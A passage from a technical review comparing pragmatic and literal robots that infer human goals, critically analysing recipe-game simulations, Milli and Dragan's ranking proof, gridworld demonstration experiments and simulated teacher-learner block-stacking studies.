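Their next experiment separates the two. It has three ingredients, four recipes and four kinds of human. The human either signals or doesn't, and she either always picks her best action or is Boltzmann-rational, which means she sometimes makes mistakes. The paper's main text gives one success rate for each kind. The rate is above 90% if she signals, whether or not she makes mistakes. If she doesn't signal, it is about 70% when she makes no mistakes and about 40% when she does.

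Each of those results is an average over four robots, two pragmatic and two literal, so none is for pragmatic robots alone. The paper's appendix gives all sixteen combinations, shown here as the share of games that ended in the right meal.

| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes | Average |
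|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, makes mistakes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Oblivious, no mistakes | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Oblivious, makes mistakes | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Success depends far more on whether the human signals than on whether the robot is pragmatic. When the human makes no mistakes, the literal pair (a literal human with a literal robot) succeeds in 70% of games. If the human starts to signal, the rate rises to 100% even with a literal robot, so a pragmatic robot cannot improve it. Making only the robot pragmatic barely changes the 70% rate.

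The robot's model has more effect when the human makes mistakes. When she doesn't signal, she and a literal robot succeed in 48% of games, and a pragmatic robot that expects mistakes lowers this to 41%. When she does signal, the success rate is 75% with the literal robot and 97% with the pragmatic one. Milli and Dragan proved this ranking of the four pairings a year later.

Even so, the pragmatic reading does not account for the whole jump from 75% to 97%, because a literal robot that expects no mistakes also gets 97% with the same error-prone teacher. The literal robot that expects mistakes does worse, probably because it attributes some of her signals to chance. The pragmatic robot that expects mistakes and the literal robot that doesn't are within about three points of each other in every row, so a designer would have little reason to prefer either one based on these results.

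The first pragmatic robot beat the literal robot that expects no mistakes, by 74% to 70%, when the human was oblivious and made none. That shouldn't happen on average, because the planner computed the literal robot's behaviour for exactly that human, so it is by construction the best partner. Chance is the most likely explanation. Malik and colleagues don't say how many games each figure is based on. With 200 games each, the four-point gap would be about one standard error, and the matched literal robot's seven-point advantage in the bottom row would be about one and a half, so that advantage could also be due to chance.

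The top two rows have a different problem. The paper leaves unclear whom the pedagogic human is teaching. She may use signals that suit a pragmatic robot whichever robot she has, or she may know which robot she has and choose signals it will understand. In the first case, she would wait, which never happens in the model of the literal robot that expects no mistakes. That robot would then be in the same position as the pragmatic robot with the bread. It still scored 100%, which is easier to explain if she adapts to it. A real person could only do that if she knew how the robot interprets her.

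A larger run paired more kinds of human with robots trained on each kind. Some of these humans picked at random 1% or 10% of the time, and some liked waiting, earning 0.25 points for each wait compared with 1 point for the right meal. This preference is a good test of a code in which waiting means "sandwich", because a person who likes to wait will sometimes do so when she wants soup. Malik and colleagues again report that pairs with a pedagogic human succeeded much more often and were harmed less by her errors and biases.

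### Twelve people, a student and an observer

The humans in this game so far have been simulated, but Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people played it on a screen with both robots. Each person played four games with each robot, and the number of possible recipes rose from two to five over the four games. Each game had three ingredients and two turns. The robot moved first, and the participant saw its choice before making their own.

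Across all the games, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). With two, three or four recipes, there was no real difference. With five, the pragmatic robot succeeded significantly more often, but each participant played that version only once with each robot, so this result is based on 24 games.

The participants' opinions were clearer. They rated the pragmatic robot higher on every scale, including trust and how smoothly the work went, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. One man found the literal robot easier to work with but still preferred the pragmatic one because he felt more "understood" by it.

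All 12 participants knew that both robots were uncertain and roughly how each would interpret their actions. The researchers had told them that one robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and that the other was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. They also told participants which robot was which so that they could adjust. The labels may have affected the ratings too, since "student" and "observer" suggest different amounts of involvement even before either robot had made anything.

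Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one said that with either she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If most of them did this, the pilot mainly compared a pragmatic and a literal robot that were both working with a teacher. Similar success rates with up to four recipes would then be expected, because in the simulation an error-free teacher got a perfect score with either kind of robot, as long as the literal one didn't expect mistakes.

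The study is also some evidence that people teach without being asked to. Many participants taught the robot even though they had been told that it did not expect teaching. But they were in a laboratory, knew that the robot was trying to work out their recipe, and had little else to think about. Malik and colleagues add that a two-turn game may make teaching unusually easy. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, which may have helped them guess how the robots worked. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the main text, which is a better description than the "strong evidence" they claim in the appendix.

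In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant with real people on a longer task, building houses in Minecraft. People needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant than without it, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. An assistant can therefore be useful to real people without having trained on deliberate signals. The study did not compare the assistant with a pragmatic version.

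To learn how a pragmatic robot affects people who don't know it is uncertain, the pilot would have needed a group who heard nothing about students or observers and assumed the robot already had the recipe.

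## Gridworld demonstrations by real people: the case for the literal robot

Ho and colleagues had already tested a group close to the missing one in 2016. In the second experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, half of the participants crossed a coloured grid without teaching anyone, and the other half knew that someone would learn from them. In 2019, Milli and Dragan tested a literal and a pragmatic robot on both sets of demonstrations to compare all four pairings of human and robot, with real people in the human role.

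The experiment tested a proven ranking of the four human-robot pairs. The data agreed with part of the ranking, but the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one even with the people who were teaching.

### A ranking in three lines

Let $U(H, R)$ be the average payoff when the human behaves like $H$ and the robot like $R$. The payoff can be the reward the pair earns, as in the assistance game, or the probability that the robot names the right goal. Milli and Dragan's proof works for either, as long as the human and the robot share the payoff.

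Start with an oblivious human, $H_0$. The literal robot $R_0$ is the best response to her, which means that no other robot gets a higher payoff with her. The pedagogic human $H_1$ is an improving response to that robot, which means that she does at least as well with it as $H_0$ did. The pragmatic robot $R_1$ is then the best response to $H_1$. (The paper twice describes this robot as assuming a "literal" human. Its formulas use the pedagogic human, so this is a slip in the wording.)

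The human has to meet a much lower standard than the robot. She doesn't need to find the best way to teach and can be irrational in any way at all, provided that a literal robot is no worse off with her than with someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan rank the pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human first, then the literal robot with a pedagogic human, then the literal robot with an oblivious one, and last the pragmatic robot with an oblivious one. Each step down the ranking takes one line to prove:

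1. $U(H_1, R_1) \ge U(H_1, R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_0)$, because $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$.
3. $U(H_0, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

The inequalities allow ties, so Milli and Dragan slightly overstate the result when they write that the pragmatic robot with an oblivious human will "always do worse" than the literal robot with a pedagogic one. Ties between the two robots are also easy to find. One occurs in the earlier example of the walk past the grass if the robot can't ask and has to guess the rule. Both robots guess "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement. Both are right 75% of the time with an oblivious human and 100% of the time with a pedagogic one, so the choice of robot makes no difference.

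The proof also assumes that the teacher expects a literal robot. A teacher who expects a pragmatic robot may use a subtler signal, like the wait in the recipe game, and a literal robot may infer nothing from it. The second line can then fail, although the other two still hold.

### From the ranking to a choice of robot

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is safer if the designer doesn't know whether people will teach, because the mismatched pair with the literal robot does better than the other mismatched pair. But the two pairs differ in their humans as well as their robots, and the designer can choose only the robot.

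Two other differences matter for that choice. One is the loss from using a pragmatic robot with an oblivious human, and the other is the gain from using it with a pedagogic human:

$$L = U(H_0, R_0) - U(H_0, R_1), \qquad G = U(H_1, R_1) - U(H_1, R_0)$$

The third and first lines of the proof guarantee that neither $L$ nor $G$ is negative, but $L$ need not be larger than $G$. Payoffs of 100, 60, 50 and 49 satisfy the ranking and make $L$ 1 and $G$ 40. Payoffs of 100, 99, 60 and 20 also satisfy it, but make $L$ 40 and $G$ 1.

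Milli and Dragan stop at the ranking, so the next step is not theirs. Suppose that a share $p$ of the people the robot meets are pedagogic and the rest are oblivious. Switching from the literal to the pragmatic robot changes the average payoff by $pG - (1-p)L$. This is zero when

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L + G}$$

and the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than this share of people teach. With the first set of payoffs that is about 2% of people, and with the second about 98%. In the grass example $L = G = 1$, which gives the break-even share of 1/2 found there.

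The recipe game gives a less artificial break-even share, 24%. This follows from the loss of 7 percentage points and gain of 22 that Malik and colleagues found with an error-prone human and robots that expected errors. It is only a rough estimate, given the doubts about both figures.

The ranking is enough for a designer who cares only about the worst case to choose the literal robot, because its lower payoff, $U(H_0, R_0)$, is at least as high as the pragmatic robot's, $U(H_0, R_1)$. But a designer who wants to lose as little as possible by choosing the wrong robot has to compare $L$ with $G$ again. The payoffs are also averages over all the goals a person might have, so the ranking doesn't show whether someone with an unexpected goal can correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac see the pragmatic robot's advantage in allowing such corrections.

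So the case for the literal robot depends on measuring $L$ and $G$ with real people.

### Safe and dangerous tiles

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant moved a figure across a grid to a yellow square worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents.

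Participants first practised with all eight reward functions. They then played a round with each one, this time after the researchers told them which colours were safe. People in the "do" group earned points only for their own walk. People in the "show" group earned those points too, but they knew that another person would watch the walk and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. After the researchers dropped two people with missing data, there were 29 people in each group and 464 walks in all.

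The "do" group took efficient routes. The "show" group wandered over several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available. They also walked in loops, returning to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the "do" group. Looping between two orange tiles is a good way to show someone that orange is safe, though it doesn't help reach the goal.

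Teaching did not lower people's scores. They could step on safe tiles as often as they liked without losing points, and the two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80). The experiment was therefore a favourable setting for a pragmatic robot, since people also had a financial incentive to teach.

Ho and colleagues also ran a standard IRL program on the walks. The program assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, but it still recovered the true rewards more accurately from the "show" group than from the "do" group. This is evidence from real people for the middle inequality of the ranking, because a literal learner did better with people who were trying to teach.

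### How the robots read the walks

Milli and Dragan's robots start by assigning a probability of 1/8 to each reward function and update these probabilities after every step. At the end, each robot picks the most probable reward function. Its score is how often it picks the right one, and random guessing would score 12.5%.

The literal robot expects a Boltzmann-rational walker who wants points. The pragmatic robot expects a walker who wants points and also wants to convince a literal robot of the truth. In each step she receives

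$$r' = r + \kappa\,(b_{t+1} - b_t)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $b_t$ is the literal robot's belief in the true reward function before the step and $b_{t+1}$ is its belief afterwards. The parameter κ sets how much she cares about teaching. At κ = 10, for instance, a step that raises the belief by 0.2 is worth 2 points to her, as much as avoiding a dangerous tile.

Both models come from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that reanalysed the same walks. Ho and colleagues chose parameter values that made simulated walks resemble real people's, and Milli and Dragan kept those values.

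### The literal robot does as well with teachers

The text of the 2019 paper ranks the four accuracies with real people. Only the top two places differ from the ranking Milli and Dragan had proved.

| Place | Proved | Found with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Literal robot, "show" group |
| 2 | Literal robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, "show" group |
| 3 | Literal robot, oblivious human | Literal robot, "do" group |
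| 4 | Pragmatic robot, oblivious human | Pragmatic robot, "do" group |

The difference between the first two places was small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, it makes $G$ slightly negative. Since the literal robot was also ahead with the "do" group, no share of teachers would then be large enough to justify a pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan also conclude from these data that the robot should be literal whichever kind of human it has.

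This doesn't contradict the proof. Its first line requires the pragmatic robot to be the best response to the actual person, but this robot was the best response to a model of her.

The significant difference Milli and Dragan report is between the two mismatched pairs, which ranked first and fourth. As in the theory, that comparison changes both the human and the robot, and the "show" group's walks were more informative to begin with. They report no separate test of $L$, the difference between the two robots with the "do" group. So the data are good evidence against a large $G$ in this task and weaker evidence about the size of $L$.

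The scoring also ignores how confident the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure of the wrong reward function scores the same as one that is 30% sure of it and would have stopped to ask. If the pragmatic robot is more confident in its mistakes, as it is on the grass, then accuracy understates the harm they would do in a task where the robot can ask.

Both robots did better with the "show" group than either did with the "do" group, so getting people to teach helped more than changing the robot's assumption about them. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, and that simpler robots may be better for that reason.

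### Teachers who were not teaching

Milli and Dragan then replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly. The pragmatic robot now beat the literal one, as the proof requires, so the problem had to lie in some difference between the model and the real people.

"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" suggests that some of the people in the "show" group may not really have been teaching. This would hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one, because the pragmatic robot has the highest payoff in the ranking when the human is teaching and the lowest when the human is oblivious, with the literal robot's two payoffs in between.

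To check, they compared how well the two models fitted each person. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the "do" group, while the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of the "show" group. The first figure is 26 people out of 29. The second can't be a share of 29 people but is exactly 21 out of 30, so their "show" group may have had one more member than that of Ho and colleagues. Both figures are rough. The pedagogic model fitted better for about one in ten of the "do" group, who had nobody to teach, which suggests that the sorting makes some mistakes.

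Next they simulated teachers who differed in this way. In the first version, some teachers were oblivious. In the second, each teacher followed the pedagogic model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise.

| Simulated "show" group | Pragmatic robot's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the pedagogic model | About 100% (implied by the reported ten-point drop) |
| 70% follow the pedagogic model and 30% the literal one | 90% |
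| Everyone mixes the two with α = 0.5 | 97% |
| Everyone mixes the two, each with their own best-fitting α | 90% |

The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed in any of them.

The second row implies a figure that the paper's text doesn't state. If the pragmatic robot is right every time with the 70% and 90% of the time overall, it must be right about two-thirds of the time with the other 30%. That is roughly its accuracy with a simulated person who is only doing the task.

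The last two rows show that the result depends on how the teaching is spread across people. With α = 0.5 for everybody, each walk probably contains a few clear signals, and a few may be enough. The individual values of α fell into two rough clusters: some people taught a lot and others very little. A robot that relies on signals from the second group will not get the signals it needs.

Still, Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation. In the simulation, a pragmatic robot at 90% is ahead of the literal one, so the break-even share must be below 70%. With the real "show" group, the pragmatic robot was level with the literal one or slightly behind. Something else about real people accounts for the rest of the pragmatic robot's shortfall, and the paper doesn't identify what.

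One possibility is that people teach in ways the model doesn't include. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, for example, the researchers' model of teaching predicted that people with a partner to inform would walk like everyone else when the goal was in the lower right corner. But they swerved more often, changing direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues thought these people may have been trying to make it obvious that they were heading straight for the goal. A robot that interprets each step as a chosen signal, but has the wrong list of signals, could easily misread a swerve, while a literal robot would treat it as noise.

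Another possibility is the amount of noise that each robot expects. For a person doing the task, the 2018 study uses a temperature (1/β) of 0.08 to imitate real people and 3.0 to represent the person a naive observer expects to see. A step worth 2 points less than another is about 70 billion times less likely at 0.08, but only about half as likely at 3.0. The pedagogic model uses a temperature of 1.0, which makes the same step about seven times less likely.

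Milli and Dragan say that they used the study's parameters, but they don't say which of the two values their literal robot had. If the value was 3.0, an odd step would barely have affected the robot's belief, and some of its robustness would come from expecting noise rather than from reading people literally. In the recipe game, too, how much noise a robot expected mattered about as much as whether it was pragmatic.

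Milli and Dragan give more weight to the unexplained part, arguing that the best reason to choose the literal robot is that it copes better with unforeseen departures from the model. This is plausible, but they are generalising from one grid, one group of online workers and one model of teaching whose parameters other researchers had chosen by eye. A different model of teachers might have coped better.

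### Why a better model of people may not help

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour. The mixture predicted the "show" group's steps far better than either model alone, but using it didn't improve the robot's accuracy.

They explain this by distinguishing two jobs that a model of a person can do. One is to predict her behaviour when you know her goal. The other is to infer her goal when you see her behaviour. They prove that a model can be better at the first and worse at the second, using a small dataset that is easier to follow if we imagine three paths in a park. Nine people walk to goal A or goal B:

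| | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| People going to A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People going to B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, for A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To score prediction, multiply together the probabilities that a model gives to what each person did:

$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac23\right)^6\left(\tfrac13\right)^3 = \tfrac{64}{19683} \qquad \text{Model 2: } \left(\tfrac23\right)^4\left(\tfrac13\right)^5 = \tfrac{16}{19683}$$

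Model 1 is four times better. To score inference, start with a belief of 1/2 in each goal, apply Bayes' rule to each walk, and multiply together the probabilities given to the true goals. Under both models the left path proves that the goal is A and the right path proves that it is B, so only the three walks on the middle path affect the score. Model 1 considers the middle path equally likely for either goal and stays at 1/2 each time. Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3, which is right for two of the three people:

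$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac18 = 0.125 \qquad \text{Model 2: } \tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

So the model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and the result would go the other way. Only two people took the middle path to B, so the exponent should be 2 and the claim stands.)

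However, the example is less damaging to good models than it looks. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, but it loses because the robot starts with a belief of 1/2 in each goal while six of the nine people are going to B. Model 2 exaggerates how often people take the middle path to B, which happens to offset the wrong starting belief. If the robot starts with 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, Model 1 scores 4/27, or about 0.148, and Model 2 drops to 16/125, or 0.128, so the better predictor is also better at inference.

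A wrong starting belief can't explain what went wrong with the tiles. Everyone walked once with each of the eight reward functions, so a starting belief of 1/8 in each was correct.

A model can predict people better yet infer their goals worse, even when its starting belief about those goals is correct. Suppose two goals are equally common, and people take the route that suits their goal three times in four. They could walk at any of four speeds, but nearly everyone walks at the same one whatever the goal. One model predicts the speed correctly but assigns equal probability to both routes. A second model has the right route probabilities for each goal but assigns equal probability to all four speeds. Over four typical walks, the first model's prediction score is about 150 times higher, but it can't infer anything about the goal. The second model picks the right goal three times in four from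 a single walk. Predicting people well depends mostly on getting their common habits right, and many of those habits are unrelated to what they want.

Something like this may have happened with the mixture model. Milli and Dragan were surprised to find that mixing even 1% of one model into 99% of the other gave a far better fit than either model alone. This is probably because each model on its own gives almost no probability to some of the steps people took, and the score multiplies probabilities, so each such step lowers it sharply. Mixing in a little of the other model makes those steps less improbable and raises the score a great deal, though the robot may have learned nothing new about which colours are safe.

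Milli and Dragan mention the direct alternative of fitting the model to infer goals well. They warn that this is harder to compute, because each walk's score then depends on how well every rival goal would have explained the walk.

### When people watch the same walks

Ho and colleagues had already shown the 464 walks to human observers in their 2018 study, and the results are more favourable to pragmatic reading. Each observer watched one walk and then judged whether each of the three colours was safe. The researchers told some observers, but not others, that the walker knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe. Two observers from each group watched each walk, so about half of the observers misunderstood what the walker was doing.

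Walks from the "show" group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, while believing that the walker was teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the first effect would raise accuracy to about 86% and the second to 82%.

The two effects did not detectably depend on each other. Observers who mistook an ordinary walk for a lesson did not do noticeably worse, whereas the pragmatic robot came last with those walks. People also became slightly more confident when they believed they were watching a teacher, by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but in their case accuracy rose slightly too.

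This suggests that the 2019 result had more to do with the particular pragmatic robot than with pragmatic interpretation in general. People may adjust how much they read into a walk after seeing a few steps, which a robot with a fixed model of the walker can't do. But the benefit of believing the walker was teaching only just reached statistical significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in that benefit between the two groups of walks. The instruction may also have helped simply by making people watch more carefully.

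## Simulated teachers and learners: all four pairings with trained agents

In the tile experiment, some people in the "show" group probably weren't teaching, so it was hard to tell how much a pragmatic robot gains from a person who is teaching. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the teacher as well as the learner. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) did this with two simulated robot arms in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*. One arm demonstrates tasks with coloured blocks, and the other has to work out the goal of each demonstration and learn to reach it.

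The experiments covered all four pairings of teacher and learner. With few demonstrations, the pragmatic learner did much better than the literal one even when the teacher made no effort to inform it. This learner is pragmatic in the sense that it practises recognising its own goals from its own movements. It doesn't reason about why the teacher chose a demonstration, so the result doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's proof that a pragmatic robot can at best tie with a literal one if the human is oblivious.

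### Three blocks and 35 goals

A goal is an arrangement of three blocks, described by nine yes-or-no facts. Three facts are about which pairs of blocks are close together, and six are about which block is on top of which. Only 35 combinations are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids.

Many demonstrations fit more than one goal. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue close to green. The obvious move is to carry blue to green, but this also brings it close to red, so the learner can't tell which of the two the teacher had in mind. Carrying green to blue instead takes green away from red, so the learner can tell that the teacher meant green.

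Both teachers learn to reach every goal by reinforcement learning. The naive teacher earns reward only for getting the blocks into the right arrangement, which makes it the counterpart of the oblivious human. The pedagogical teacher earns an extra point whenever it reaches a goal and its movements also identify that goal. The test for this is Bayes' rule, applied to the whole demonstration $d$:

$$P(g \mid d) \propto P(g) \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

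Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the teacher's own policy, the probability that it would make movement $a_i$ in state $s_i$ if its goal were $g$. All goals start out equally likely. The teacher gets the point if the calculation returns the goal it was pursuing.

The bonus made the teacher's goal easier to identify. The pedagogical teacher's movements identified its goal 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the naive teacher. Each teacher also demonstrated both goals in 500 sampled situations where two goals are easy to confuse. The naive teacher's two demonstrations achieved the same goal in 64% of these situations, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher. In those cases, an observer could not tell the two demonstrations apart by their results.

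### What the pragmatic learner does differently

Both learners infer the goal with the same formula, but each uses its own policy in place of the teacher's, in effect assuming that the teacher moves as the learner would. The teacher then tells the learner whether its guess was right. If the guess was right, the learner keeps the demonstration to train on. Either way, it tries to reach the goal it inferred and learns from the attempt.

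The pragmatic learner gets the same bonus as the pedagogical teacher, an extra point each time it reaches its goal by movements that identify the goal. This bonus is the only difference between the pragmatic and literal learners. The pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher's intentions, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe their subject as "different from detecting if the teacher is pedagogical or not".

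The bonus can still lead to the same beliefs as a pragmatic reading. The paper's appendix has a smaller task in which an agent draws two balls from a box. Drawing pink and then orange reaches goal 1, while drawing orange and then pink reaches both goal 1 and goal 2. Suppose a literal learner uses these two sequences equally often for goal 1. When it sees a teacher draw orange and then pink, it gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3, by the same arithmetic as for the walk on the pavement. A learner with the bonus comes to draw only pink and then orange for goal 1, because the other order wouldn't identify the goal, so it gives goal 1 a probability of 0 when it sees the teacher draw orange and then pink.

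These are the same beliefs that the literal and pragmatic robots hold in the grass example. The pragmatic learner has trained itself to be clear and uses itself as the model of the teacher, so it assumes every teacher is clear. If a naive teacher pursuing goal 1 draws orange and then pink, both learners wrongly guess goal 2, but only the pragmatic learner has ruled out goal 1.

### The four pairings

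The researchers trained learners with 100, 500 or 1,000 demonstrations per goal. They then measured how often each learner inferred the goal of a new demonstration and how often it could reach a goal itself.

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred: 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Goals reached: 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 30.9% | 68.9% | 75.3% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 93.3% |
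| Naive | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% | 84.8% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

The second row applies to a human who doesn't know that the robot is uncertain. With 100 demonstrations per goal, pragmatism nearly doubled the share of goals that the learner correctly inferred from the naive teacher, a gain of 30 percentage points, compared with 20 when the teacher was pedagogical. The gain with the naive teacher fell to about 7 points with 500 demonstrations and 0.7 with 1,000, and the last of these could easily be due to chance. The pragmatic learner also reached more goals in all three cases, though by only 3 points with 1,000 demonstrations.

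With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, the reverse of what Malik and colleagues found in the recipe game. With 1,000 demonstrations, the teacher again mattered more for inference. One likely reason is that the naive teacher's demonstrations are too ambiguous for any learner to do much better. Even with a perfect model of itself, the naive teacher could identify only 83.4% of its own goals, so learners that reach 76% are already fairly close to the limit.

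The figures are averages over five training runs according to the main text of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, or ten according to an appendix. Results with 100 demonstrations vary a good deal between runs, but a 30-point gap is far larger than that variation.

The evidence on learning speed is thinner because the paper plots curves for the four pairings and gives few numbers. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pragmatic learner mastered the goals even with a naive teacher, if reaching 84.8% of them counts as mastery, while a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher did not. In the ball task, the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner reached every goal in about half the time that the naive teacher and literal learner needed, but both partners differ between these pairings, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

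### Why it helped with a teacher who wasn't teaching

Milli and Dragan's proof assumes that the literal robot has an accurate model of the oblivious human, but the literal learner here doesn't. It uses its own partly trained policy as its model of the teacher, and with 100 demonstrations that policy reaches only half of the goals. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to such a learner.

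A poor policy also limits the learner's training data, because the learner keeps only the demonstrations it interprets correctly. A learner that infers 31% of goals discards about two thirds of what the teacher shows it, so its policy stays poor and its next guesses stay unreliable. The bonus probably breaks this cycle by pushing the learner to behave differently for different goals. The formula can then use those differences to infer the goal, whichever teacher gives the demonstration. With 1,000 demonstrations, the literal learner develops these differences without the bonus, and its disadvantage with the naive teacher disappears.

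The experiment doesn't rule out that the bonus helped simply by increasing the reward for success. The learner gets the bonus only when it has reached its goal, and larger rewards might speed up learning by themselves. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mention further experiments in which the size of the bonus made no difference to performance, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they don't report those results. A better control would give the same bonus for every success, whether or not the movements identified the goal.

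They did test the alternative that Milli and Dragan had mentioned, fitting a model directly to infer goals. They trained a separate neural network on the teacher's demonstrations and the true goals. With 100 naive demonstrations per goal, it was right 38.4% of the time, better than the literal learner but far behind the pragmatic learner's 61.3%. With 1,000, it reached 68.2%, behind both learners. A learner that already moves much as the teacher does can manage with less data than one that has to learn the teacher's habits from scratch.

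### Three meanings of "pragmatic" in one year

The same three researchers used the word in two other senses in 2022, and the effect of pragmatism on the learner depended on which sense they used.

The ball task first appeared in a short paper, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022). The learner knows that most of the balls in the box are purple. If the teacher draws unexpectedly few purple balls five times in a row, the learner concludes that the teacher is avoiding them and that purple balls don't help to reach a goal. This learner is much closer to the pragmatic robot, since it infers something from what the teacher chose not to do. The paper reports that pragmatism helps "if the tutor is pedagogical".

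The appendix to the block-stacking paper repeats that sentence almost word for word, although "pragmatic learner" now means the learner with the bonus. It also says the conclusions match those of the block task, but they don't quite match, because in the block task the largest gain in inferring goals came with the naive teacher.

*Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) studies a third version, in which the teacher gives instructions. The blocks are plain red, plain blue and striped blue, and the teacher may name only one feature of each, so "Put the blue block next to the red one" fits two goals. The naive teacher picks at random among the instructions that fit its goal. When the goal is to put the striped blue block next to the red one, eight instructions fit but only two are unambiguous, and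 the pedagogical teacher uses only those two.

Here the learner repeats the goal back in different words, and the teacher says whether that is what it meant. A pragmatic learner that hears "no" becomes less likely to use those words for that goal. It interprets instructions by how it would phrase them itself, so this feedback gradually adapts it to the teacher. The pragmatic learner also learned faster than the literal learner when the teacher was naive. Other teachers preferred to mention colour or texture, which made their instructions clear only to someone who knew the preference. The pragmatic learner picked up the preference and did nearly as well as with a pedagogical teacher, while the literal learner couldn't benefit from it.

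This version may suit an oblivious human better than the others, because a person can have a consistent habit without meaning to convey anything by it. But it depends entirely on the human correcting the robot's paraphrase, and someone who believes the robot already understands her has little reason to listen to it.

### From trained teachers to people

The correction is also a problem for the block-stacking result. The naive teacher moves like an oblivious human, but after every demonstration it tells the learner whether the guess was right. A person can do that only if she knows the robot is guessing, so the naive teacher corresponds to an aware human who doesn't bother to make her actions clear but does check the robot's guesses. Without this feedback, neither learner would know which demonstrations to keep, and the pragmatic learner's confident mistakes might do more damage.

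The learner assumes that a naive teacher moves much as the learner itself would. The simulation also makes this assumption unusually safe, because teacher and learner have the same kind of arm, the same network design and much the same training. A person reaching for a block has a different body and different habits. Ho and colleagues found that some people in the tile experiment took walks of more than 25 steps on a small grid, so long that the researchers had to change how they fitted their model to include them. A robot that expected people to move as it does would have trouble interpreting such walks.

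The paper's "few demonstrations regime" uses 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, or 3,500 in total. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 29 hours to give them. With ten per goal, which is closer to what someone might tolerate, none of the four pairings mastered all the goals, although the pedagogical teacher with the pragmatic learner still did best.

The pedagogical teacher also doesn't resemble a human teacher. It makes its demonstrations clear to an observer with its own habits and ignores what the particular learner believes, a limitation that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge. Members of the same group later built a teacher that does account for the learner's beliefs, described in *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023). This teacher first watches a learner move around a simple grid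 and infers its goal and how far it can see. It then picks the demonstration that should help this learner most, after subtracting a penalty that rises with the demonstration's length. Learners did better with this teacher than with teachers that ignored differences between learners, and the advantage grew as the teacher's model of the learner became more accurate. But the learner already has a goal and the teacher has to infer it, so we can learn little from the study about how a robot should interpret a person.

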